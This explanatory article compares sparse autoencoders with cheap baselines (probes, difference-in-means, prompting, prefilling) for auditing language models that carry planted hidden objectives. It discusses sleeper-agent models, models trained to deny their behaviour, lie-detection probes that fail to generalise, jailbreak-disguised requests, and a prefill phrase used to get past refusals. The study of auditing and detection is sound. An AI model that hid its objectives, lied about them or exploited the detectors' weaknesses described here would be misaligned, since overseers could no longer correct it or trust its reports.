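# Can cheap baselines match sparse autoencoders at finding planted objectives in language models?

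## What an auditor looks for and which tools are compared

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations and on scores for its answers. This training can give the model a goal its developers never intended, and they may not notice because the model still gives sensible answers nearly all the time. An alignment audit is a systematic investigation into whether a model has such a goal.

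Some of the auditor's tools only exchange text with the model, while others read the numbers inside it. One tool of the second kind that has drawn a lot of interest is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites those numbers as a short list of readable features. Training an SAE for a large model takes a lot of computing, and much simpler methods have matched or beaten SAEs in several large comparisons. Whether they also do so in an audit, where nobody has told the auditor what to look for, depends on the part of the audit.

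### Planted objectives

Researchers in this field define a model's "objective" by its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say that a model has an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including settings its training never covered. The definition does not depend on what happens inside the model. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. They compare such a model to a corporate spy who does the day job well, so an employer can learn little about the spy's loyalties from the quality of the work.

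When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the tool is bad. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) cites this lack of a known truth as a reason to study failures that researchers induce on purpose. Researchers therefore plant an objective by training a goal or behaviour into a model (the target model), then give the model to auditors who do not know what the objective is. In this exercise, called an auditing game, the researchers know the right answer, so they can grade the auditors and their tools. Papers often call the target model a "model organism", by analogy with the laboratory mouse.

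Researchers commonly plant a behaviour in one of two ways. In transcript distillation, they train the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train it on invented documents that describe the behaviour, and the model comes to act out the description. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods to build 56 target models covering 14 behaviours, from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour they generated 3,000 demonstration conversations and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones. Their 40,000 documents described fictional evaluations in which an invented model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour, and at test time the researchers told the trained model that it was PRISM-4. Some of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them further not to.

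Planting a goal in a model takes more work than planting a habit. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would do whatever it had learned reward models score highly. A reward model is a program that imitates human raters and supplies the scores used in training. They invented 52 scoring errors, such as reward models favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing all of them. Then they trained it to exploit 47. The model also exploited the other five, which is expected if it had learned a general goal and hard to explain if it had learned 47 separate habits.

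An objective that arises by accident probably differs from a planted one. Marks and colleagues expect a real one to emerge from some combination of pretraining and fine-tuning data, and perhaps no document would state it. Their own model's training data stated the objective explicitly. This makes it easier to find by searching the data, and also by using an SAE, since people interpret SAE features by looking at training texts.

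How a behaviour is planted also affects which tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared 61 small models planted with seven techniques. How easily interpretability tools, which read a model's internals, exposed the behaviour varied a great deal with the training method, the behaviour and the model's architecture, and more realistic training often produced models that were harder to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a distortion in the opposite direction. In 80 target models from an earlier release, conversational quality had dropped to 85.7 percent of the original model's score, and a measure of how natural the written reasoning looked had dropped to 46.7 percent. They retrained all 80 on pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. Where general ability recovered most, so did the performance of the logit lens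 at recovering the planted rule. The logit lens takes little compute and shows which words the middle layers already favour. Crude planting can therefore make some tools look better and others worse, so a ranking of tools on planted models is weaker evidence about unplanted ones, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called an activation, which is several thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. Each layer in turn adds to the numbers in that list. Here $x$ is one such list and $D$ is how many numbers it contains.

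An auditor learns little from reading the entries of $x$ one at a time, because a single entry usually responds to many unrelated concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about why. The first is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, meaning particular mixtures of the entries. The second is that a model represents more concepts than it has entries by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. If both hold, there is a long dictionary of directions to recover, and any one token uses only a few of them. An SAE is an attempt to learn that dictionary from activations alone, without a list of concepts.

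It works in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

The dot product $w_i \cdot x$ multiplies matching entries of $w_i$ and $x$ and adds up the results, so it is large when $x$ points the same way as the learned weights $w_i$. The bias $b_i$ is a learned constant. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, which switches the feature off. The numbers $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots, f_F(x)$ make up the sparse feature vector, a very long list that is almost all zeros.

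The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the features that are still on:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of $D$ numbers, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is another learned constant. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

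$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, and every active feature adds to it. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, training could shrink $f_i$ and lengthen $d_i$ to match, getting the same reconstruction for almost no penalty. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. Some keep only the $K$ largest features for each token. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the JumpReLU version, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold and penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their sizes.

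Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The reconstructed activations explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the originals, even though fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. A concept represented in the unexplained variance, which could be as much as 35 percent, will not appear in the feature list. Increasing an SAE's size also has diminishing returns, since about 65 percent of the features in the largest one never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

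A trained SAE has a few million numbered but unnamed features. Jørgensen and Hansen usefully describe it as a set of linear probes without known labels. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. For one feature in the 34-million-feature SAE, the strongest examples are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks.

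No one can label millions of features by hand. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to show a language model some texts where the feature is high and some where it is low and ask what concept the high ones have in common. A language model can then mark other texts for that concept, and the label is scored by how well those marks agree with the feature's actual values. Jørgensen and Hansen skip the language model and match features to the tags that users put on their posts in Stack Exchange forums. Either way the label is a guess. Templeton and colleagues also warn that a feature for lying shows only that the model represents lying, so an auditor can't conclude from it that the model lies.

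The simplest way to use a sparse autoencoder in an audit is to run the target model on a chosen text, rank its features by activity (at one token or summed over the whole text), and read the labels and example texts for the top features.

### The cheaper methods

A linear probe is a classifier for one concept that somebody has already chosen. The auditor collects activations from texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, and fits

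$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

so that $p$ comes out near 1 on the positive examples and near 0 on the negative ones. There is one direction $w$ and one constant $b$ to learn, where an SAE has millions of directions.

The difference in means is cheaper still, because it involves no fitting. It is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones:

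$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two entries and the concept was flattery. Two flattering texts give $(2, 0)$ and $(6, 4)$, and two plain texts give $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$. The averages are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, and their difference is $d = (2, 0)$. A text's score is the dot product of its activation with $d$. The flattering texts score 4 and 12 and the plain ones 0 and 8, so one plain text scores higher than one flattering text. The standard measure for such scores is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked positive example scores higher than a randomly picked negative one. Here it is 0.75, because three of the four possible pairs are in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

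A linear probe does better on the same four texts. It learns the direction $(1, -1)$ with $b = -1$, which gives both flattering texts $+1$ and both plain ones $-1$ before the squashing function $\sigma$, for an AUROC of 1. The second entry has the same average in both groups, so the difference in means gives it no weight. The probe uses it because both entries rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to flattery, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared movement.

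The difference in means works better than the probe for steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs in order to change its output. Adding $d = (2, 0)$ to the plain activations gives $(2, 0)$ and $(6, 4)$, which are exactly the flattering ones. Adding the probe's direction would also lower the second entry, although flattering texts do not have a lower second entry on average. Real models behave much like this toy example. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that the difference in means classified true and false statements about as accurately as a fitted probe and had more influence on the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a family of directions, running from a probe-like one to the difference in means, on three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to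 the difference in means than the best one for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

The remaining baselines, prompting and prefilling, are black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. Prompting means asking the model a question or giving it an instruction. In prefilling, the auditor also writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "What I was trained not to mention is", and the model continues from there. This can avoid a refusal because the model's training mostly shaped how it begins a reply to a question. Probes, differences in means and SAEs are white-box tools, which require the model's activations or weights.

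Semantic search does not touch the target model. A small separate model turns each document in the training data into a list of numbers, an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor's query $q$ gets an embedding $e(q)$ too, and the search ranks each document $t$ by closeness, commonly the cosine

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, t) = \frac{e(q) \cdot e(t)}{\|e(q)\|\,\|e(t)\|}$$

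which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Unlike a keyword search, this can match "movie suggestions" with a page about recommending films. It needs access to the training data, though, and a query, so the auditor must have at least a rough idea of what to look for.

### The jobs inside an audit

An audit involves at least four tasks, and the tool that does best on one may do worse than others on another, so whether SAEs "work" depends on the task.

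The most studied job is finding where a concept the auditor has already named occurs, such as which of a thousand replies are flattering. This is the only job that needs labelled examples, and where those exist a linear probe is a natural choice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE features did worse than plain probes on a task of this kind, detecting harmful requests.

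Changing behaviour means making the model do more or less of something, for example getting it to talk more freely about itself. A steering direction computed from a difference in means requires examples with and without the behaviour, but a written instruction can do the same job without any. How well a method detects something is a poor guide to how well it steers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on both tasks, and the linear probe ranked near the top at detection, with an AUROC of 0.940, but near the bottom at steering, with a score of 0.098 out of 2.

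An auditor has to form a hypothesis about a behaviour that nobody has named. In AuditBench, an investigator agent (a language model that runs the audit by itself) must end with ten written predictions of the hidden behaviour and has no list to choose from. The agent cannot train a probe, because it does not know what the positive examples would be.

Peng and colleagues base their defence of SAEs on this point. They argue that the concept was an input to the task in the experiments where SAEs lost, and the output in those where SAEs succeeded. An SAE lists candidate concepts without being told any, which a probe cannot do. This is a good argument for SAEs over probes. However, the main successes they cite are finding what predicts clicks on news headlines or a speaker's party in Congressional speeches, and tracing how a model completes a poem, none of which involves looking for a planted objective.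 An auditor with no hypothesis can also question the model, prefill its answers or search its training data with a vague query, all without an SAE. In the 2025 auditing game, such a search could have replaced the SAE that the fastest team used.

The auditor's last step is to confirm the hypothesis, because finding a suspicious document or feature does not establish that it drives the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues checked their own planted objective by telling the model, in the middle of an unrelated task, about a reward-model preference that appeared nowhere in its training, and counting how often the model then acted on it. An auditor can run the same kind of test on a candidate explanation using only text. With an SAE, the auditor can also turn the suspect feature up or down and measure whether the odd behaviour becomes more or less likely. Once the auditor can name the concept,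 they can write labelled examples of it and train a probe.

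## Recognising a concept already named: linear probes against SAE features

For an auditor who can already name the behaviour and has labelled examples of it, the alternative to a linear probe is to fit the classifier to a few SAE feature values and ignore everything else in the activation. With $k$ features allowed, the classifier is

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i f_i(x)\right)$$

where $I$ is a set of $k$ features, usually those whose average value differs most between the positive and negative examples. Researchers call this sparse probing. With $k = 1$, a single feature serves as the detector.

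A classifier built on SAE features has less information than a probe on the whole activation, because the SAE discards part of the activation. The probe should therefore do better when training data is plentiful and the test data resembles it.

The argument for sparse probing was that it should generalise better to unfamiliar data. Training sets contain spurious correlations, patterns that go with the label in those examples but not elsewhere. An ordinary probe has thousands of free weights that can fit these patterns, while a classifier limited to a handful of readable concepts should have fewer ways to learn them.

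### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this idea in March 2025. They reasoned that a useful SAE should at least come close to a well-built baseline on some task that people care about for its own sake. Their task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model from Google. Some requests included a jailbreak, text that tricks a model into answering what it would normally refuse.

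The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team added four jailbreaks to the harmful requests. They also turned some alarming texts into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting alarming vocabulary alone. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

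The out-of-distribution set, which differed systematically from the training data, had 3,850 examples from other sources, including prompts that sound toxic but are innocent. It used two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that were not in the training data, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. Where the team had jailbreaks of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set to make the test harder.

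A linear probe on layer 20 reached an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. No single feature from DeepMind's previously published SAEs could fit even the training set. Probes on 2 to 50 SAE features came close to the linear probe on in-distribution data once they used at least five features. Their performance fell more than the linear probe's on the out-of-distribution set, although the team had predicted it would fall less.

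The SAEs may have trailed the linear probe because they lacked features specific to chat. They had been trained on general text formatted as user messages, with no real replies from the model. The team retrained SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, closing roughly half the gap to the probe. In some cases the best single feature now came close to the probe. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data made no significant difference.

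Another of their measurements helps explain what went wrong. They trained an ordinary linear probe, with no limit on features, on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of the original activation $x$. AUROC fell by about 0.002 on the familiar test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE. Some of what a probe needs to recognise harmful intent disguised in a new way is therefore in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

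The SAE did help in one way, and the linear probe's score benefited from it. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples, the team found one for question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. The team removed this difference and other formatting quirks before training the final probes. Without the SAE, they would have had to spot the problem by reading the data, and they were not sure they would have.

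The figure of 0.999 comes from one model and two unseen jailbreaks, so it does not show that linear probes always generalise. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, and broad generalisation required both a new design and more varied training data. Jailbreaks remained a partly unsolved problem. But the best probe made about as few errors as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash handled the 8 percent of cases where the probe was least certain, the combined error rate was lower than that of either alone, though with wide error bars. Google has since put such probes into Gemini, so this cheap method is already in commercial use for a concept that a company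 can define and label.

### What DeepMind gave up and what it kept

After these results, Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising fundamental research on SAEs, though the probing experiment alone would not have persuaded them. They also cited other groups' negative results on steering and on making models forget dangerous knowledge, and they worried that SAEs had so few clear successes given how much work had gone into them.

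They still expected SAEs to help with exploratory debugging, where a model does something odd and nobody knows why, and gave the auditing work of Marks and colleagues as an example. They could not say why the SAE had done worse. Harmful intent may be a loose human category that the model never represents as a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Or the model may represent it cleanly and the SAE may have learned it badly, which better training could fix.

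DeepMind's position has changed little since. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes SAEs as a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it. The team also regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, since lower error did not show what an SAE could be used for. They still went on to publish a larger set of SAEs, which covers every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family and includes versions tuned for the chat models (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they did so because of a surge of work using SAEs to trace complex, multi-step behaviour inside models. Auditors of these models can therefore skip the compute-intensive step of training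 an SAE.

### The same contest on 113 datasets

One task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, some of which they expected to be hard, such as telling which headlines had run on a newspaper's front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with DeepMind's SAEs and repeated the main experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs. Two of its authors had also worked on the DeepMind post, so the studies are not fully independent, but this one covers a far wider range of tasks.

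Their scoring method, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who must choose among several tools without seeing the test answers. For each task they trained five kinds of baseline on the raw activations, from logistic regression (the ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. They picked whichever did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. Then they added probes on 16 and 128 SAE features to the candidates and repeated the procedure. If SAEs add anything, the test AUROC should improve.

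With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. The researchers had expected little from SAEs here, so they made the conditions harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent, and randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. In the label-flipping experiment, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because corrupted validation data can't be trusted to pick the better method. SAEs brought no meaningful average gain at any setting of these conditions.

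They then tested shifted data, the setting closest to the DeepMind experiment. On eight tasks they changed the test examples, for instance by translating them or by swapping historical figures for cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. The task of detecting the phrase "living room" shows why. One SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but fell to 0.64 on French sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its label was "mentions of living rooms", but it detected something closer to a string of English words. An auditor who trusts a feature's label can likewise assume that the feature detects a concept when it detects something narrower.

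Most of the apparent successes of SAE probes disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues strengthened the baseline. When both methods read only the last token of a text, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest value over all the tokens. Adopting that method raised the SAE probes' share to 19.6 percent, but the baseline was still reading only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 percent once the researchers gave the baseline a way to learn which tokens to weight most, and let both sides choose between using the last token and using all the tokens. Anthropic's baseline had used the highest value of each entry in the raw activations, which works poorly because single entries seldom mean anything.

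A linear probe also revealed the same data quality problem as an SAE. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one of the SAE features that best told them apart responded mostly to punctuation, and ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also scored punctuation highest. They still saw two advantages for the SAE. Public websites already hold labels for its features, and it can separate several unrelated patterns, while a probe has only one direction to inspect.

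One result does favour the SAE. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature for bad grammar did better than a probe on 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. This makes sense, because a probe learns the mistakes in its labels, while the SAE was trained without those labels. The advantage is narrow, and all the methods scored about the same across the whole test set.

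### Marks against Nanda

Commenters on the DeepMind post disagreed about what these experiments measure. Samuel Marks, who led the auditing study described above, argued that sparse probing does not test the main claims made for SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly and completely into human concepts, he wrote, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is hardly a claim about SAEs. Another commenter made the related point that the labels reflect what the dataset makers count as harmful. If the model represents harmfulness slightly differently, an accurate SAE will capture the model's version and score lower.

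Neel Nanda, a co-author of the post, replied that he changed his mind because of several failures together. A safety team needs to detect harmful intent, and a tool that misses it is less useful, whatever the reason. He would have been content with a narrow loss, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the SAE had failed to find the right concept or that the model had no such concept.

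Marks is right about the sparse probes, because a good SAE need not have five features that beat a direction fitted to thousands of labels. But two of the measurements do not assume that it should. The probe on reconstructed activations could use every feature and still lost 0.048 on unfamiliar data, which would not have happened if the decomposition were complete. The "living room" feature is evidence against the claim that features match concepts crisply. Marks accepted that defects such as poor reconstruction count against SAEs, at least for people who had not expected them.

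He also argued that a probe is a baseline from outside interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never look at the direction it has learned. If such a probe beats SAEs, that suggests interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought, but it does not show that SAEs are a poor way of doing it. This distinction matters a good deal to someone dividing a research budget, but less to an auditor, who just needs to find the flattering replies. Researchers can also easily go beyond using a probe as a classifier, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they read the texts that their probe scored highest.

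Marks proposed a fair test in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-authors had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender, without needing data that separated gender from profession. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had looked. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks with shifted data. They asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight features. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

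Some of the disagreement was about what interpretability is for. Nanda thought that most of the good applications of SAEs lay in discovery. Marks attributed only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to discovery. He expected more from cases where no data can isolate the target behaviour, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the human believes. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common if people put as much work into creating data as they now put into interpretability. Nobody has settled this, and experiments with planted objectives are poorly suited to settling it, because researchers who plant an objective can always produce data that isolates it.

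The two sides mostly agree on the practical question. In one reply, someone on the DeepMind side compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at unfamiliar data but often divide it in ways the user did not want. They added that a supervised method will probably do better once the user has a hypothesis. Marks agreed with most of this.

### Probes for lying in general

An auditor who does not yet know the objective has no labelled examples of it to train a probe on, but may be able to use a probe for lying in general. Researchers could train this probe on ordinary examples unrelated to the objective. A model with a hidden objective usually denies having one, and if the denial is a lie, the probe should respond to it.

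In 2024 researchers at Anthropic built probes for "sleeper agents", models that their colleagues had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then to write insecure code or insult the user. They built the probes from the model's activations on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and on the same question followed by "no". These pairs contained no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour, but the probes still predicted misbehaviour with an AUROC above 0.99 across several base models, triggers and training methods.

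This simple baseline found planted behaviour with almost no knowledge of it, which is what an auditor would want. But it worked because the models had a single, very prominent direction representing whether a prompt would trigger the behaviour. Training a model to change its behaviour sharply on a trigger may well produce such a direction, but an objective that influences the model's behaviour everywhere has no trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Anthropic's researchers left open whether the result would hold for deception that arises naturally.

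Apollo Research trained logistic regression probes on simple data and tested them on more realistic situations in which Llama 3.3 70B answered deceptively. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses. They also responded far less to everyday replies unrelated to deception, which suggests that they partly detect text about deception rather than the act of deceiving. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo also tried SAE probes and found them worse than linear ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Apollo's post about the work, describes a probe that fired on an honest response for no reason the team could find. It leaves open whether probes can detect deception when nothing in the transcript reveals it, which is the case that matters most in an audit.

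In later tests, such detectors have mostly generalised poorly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried five linear probes in a lie-detection contest, and each was significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating lies as more honest than truths. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful detector, the language model itself with extra training to answer whether it had lied. They collected lies by asking models the same question neutrally and then under pressure, and keeping the answers that contradicted each other. The extra training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training set. On held-out kinds, AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without the extra training. Detectors did generalise between superficially similar situations, such as two kinds of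 claimed inability.

Simple questions did surprisingly well in the same experiments. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 on the lie-detection task with no extra training. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked about themselves. However, many of these lies had visible causes, such as a system prompt telling the model to protect a company's image, and a reader would have no such clue with a planted objective.

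The work closest to an audit is *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, which Anthropic published in November 2025. It compared ways of detecting lies with ways of eliciting the truth, using models that researchers had deliberately made dishonest. A short summary of the study, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, reports that simple approaches worked best across its five test settings. Asking a model, in a separate query, to judge its own statements detected lies with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Training models to be honest in general, without reference to what they were hiding, raised the share of honest answers from 27 to 65 percent. So models trained to lie could often still recognise their lies, and an auditor could discover this from text alone.

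These figures depend on the models having lied. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the new claim, or it may say the words by reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, argues that the main obstacle is getting clear examples of strategic deception by models, which are needed to tell a good detector from a bad one. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in the UK AI Security Institute study *Did you lie?*, found that many existing target models fail this requirement, which makes both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors hard to interpret. Their post of the same name reports that they surveyed seven families of openly available target models and found only limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The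 builders of those models wanted them for testing audit tools, and had generally checked only that the behaviour appeared. Cooney, Africa and Irving built 13 new models and checked for the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning.

Researchers often train a model with a planted objective to deny its behaviour when asked, and the model may learn the denial as a fixed response with no belief behind it. A lie probe would then have nothing to detect, and a negative result would not be evidence about whether the objective is there. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model can also conceal a great deal without saying anything false. When a lie probe does work, the auditor learns that the model is hiding something, which is useful, but still has to find out what.

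## Changing behaviour: prompting against SAE steering on AxBench

Detectors only read a model's activations, whereas steering changes its behaviour. Steering made SAEs famous in 2024, when Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began talking about the bridge. A simpler alternative is to prompt the model to mention the bridge.

AxBench (Wu et al., ICML 2025) compares prompting, SAE steering and ten other methods on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each. For each layer, it uses 500 concepts taken from the automatic labels on DeepMind's published SAEs. This seems to favour SAEs, because every concept has a feature that supposedly represents it.

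### How AxBench scores a method

Supervised methods need labelled examples. For the positive ones, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, answer ordinary requests while working the concept into each answer. The negatives were Gemma's answers to other requests. Each concept got 144 training examples, half of them positive. The detection test added harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. If the concept were suspension bridges, a hard negative might mention the card game bridge.

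One example costs less than 0.006 US cents, so the 144 examples for one concept cost less than 0.864 cents, and the data for all 500 concepts at one layer costs less than $4.32. The actual total is lower because all the concepts share the same negative examples. An SAE needs no labels, but that saves almost no money when somebody can already name the concept.

In the steering test, the researchers steered the model at a range of strengths while it answered ten requests from a standard set. They used five of the requests to choose the best strength and the other five to compute the score. To steer with the SAE, they added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to the activations, as they did with the difference in means. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before each request.

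Another language model then judged every answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it dealt with the request ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

and it is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen print some answers rated in this way. In one, they steered Gemma towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered correctly and then added a warning to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2 for the concept, 2 for the request and 1 for fluency, so $S = 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. In another, they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It wrote a guide to Beijing. The ratings were 2, 0 and 1, which average 1, but the harmonic mean is 0.

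### What won

| Steering score (0 to 2) | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
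| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly won on the larger model and tied with LoReFT on the smaller one. The SAE did worse than the other four methods at every layer. An answer scores at least 1 if all three of its ratings are at least 1, and zero otherwise. The SAE's average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83 percent of its steered answers got a zero on at least one rating. The same was true of at least 76 percent of answers steered with the difference in means, so this low-compute white-box method also steered poorly.

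Detection gave different results. The difference in means reached an AUROC of 0.942 and the SAE feature only 0.695. But when Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled examples to pick the best-scoring feature, instead of using the feature that the concept label came from, the SAE reached 0.917. Many of these labels evidently did not describe what their features respond to. Choosing features this way made little difference to steering. On the 9B model, the features chosen with the examples scored 0.186 and 0.143, against 0.191 and 0.140 for the original ones.

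The paper cautions that the automatic labels lean towards particular words and tend to miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the poor SAE scores. Better labels might raise them.

### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Better labels would not be enough if the features that detect a concept are different from the ones that produce it, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that they usually are. One feature in the study fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had little effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, which promotes words for hair, produced a fairly normal sentence about a girl with messy hair. Features that detect concepts are common in early layers, features that produce them are common in later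 layers, and few features do both well.

The researchers proposed a quick test to tell them apart. They use the logit lens to find the words that a feature's direction should make more likely, then amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral opening such as "In my experience," and measure how much more likely those words become. The test takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needs no labelled data. On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, dropping features with low results brought SAE steering's scores to 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers, compared with 1.075 and 1.072 for prompting.

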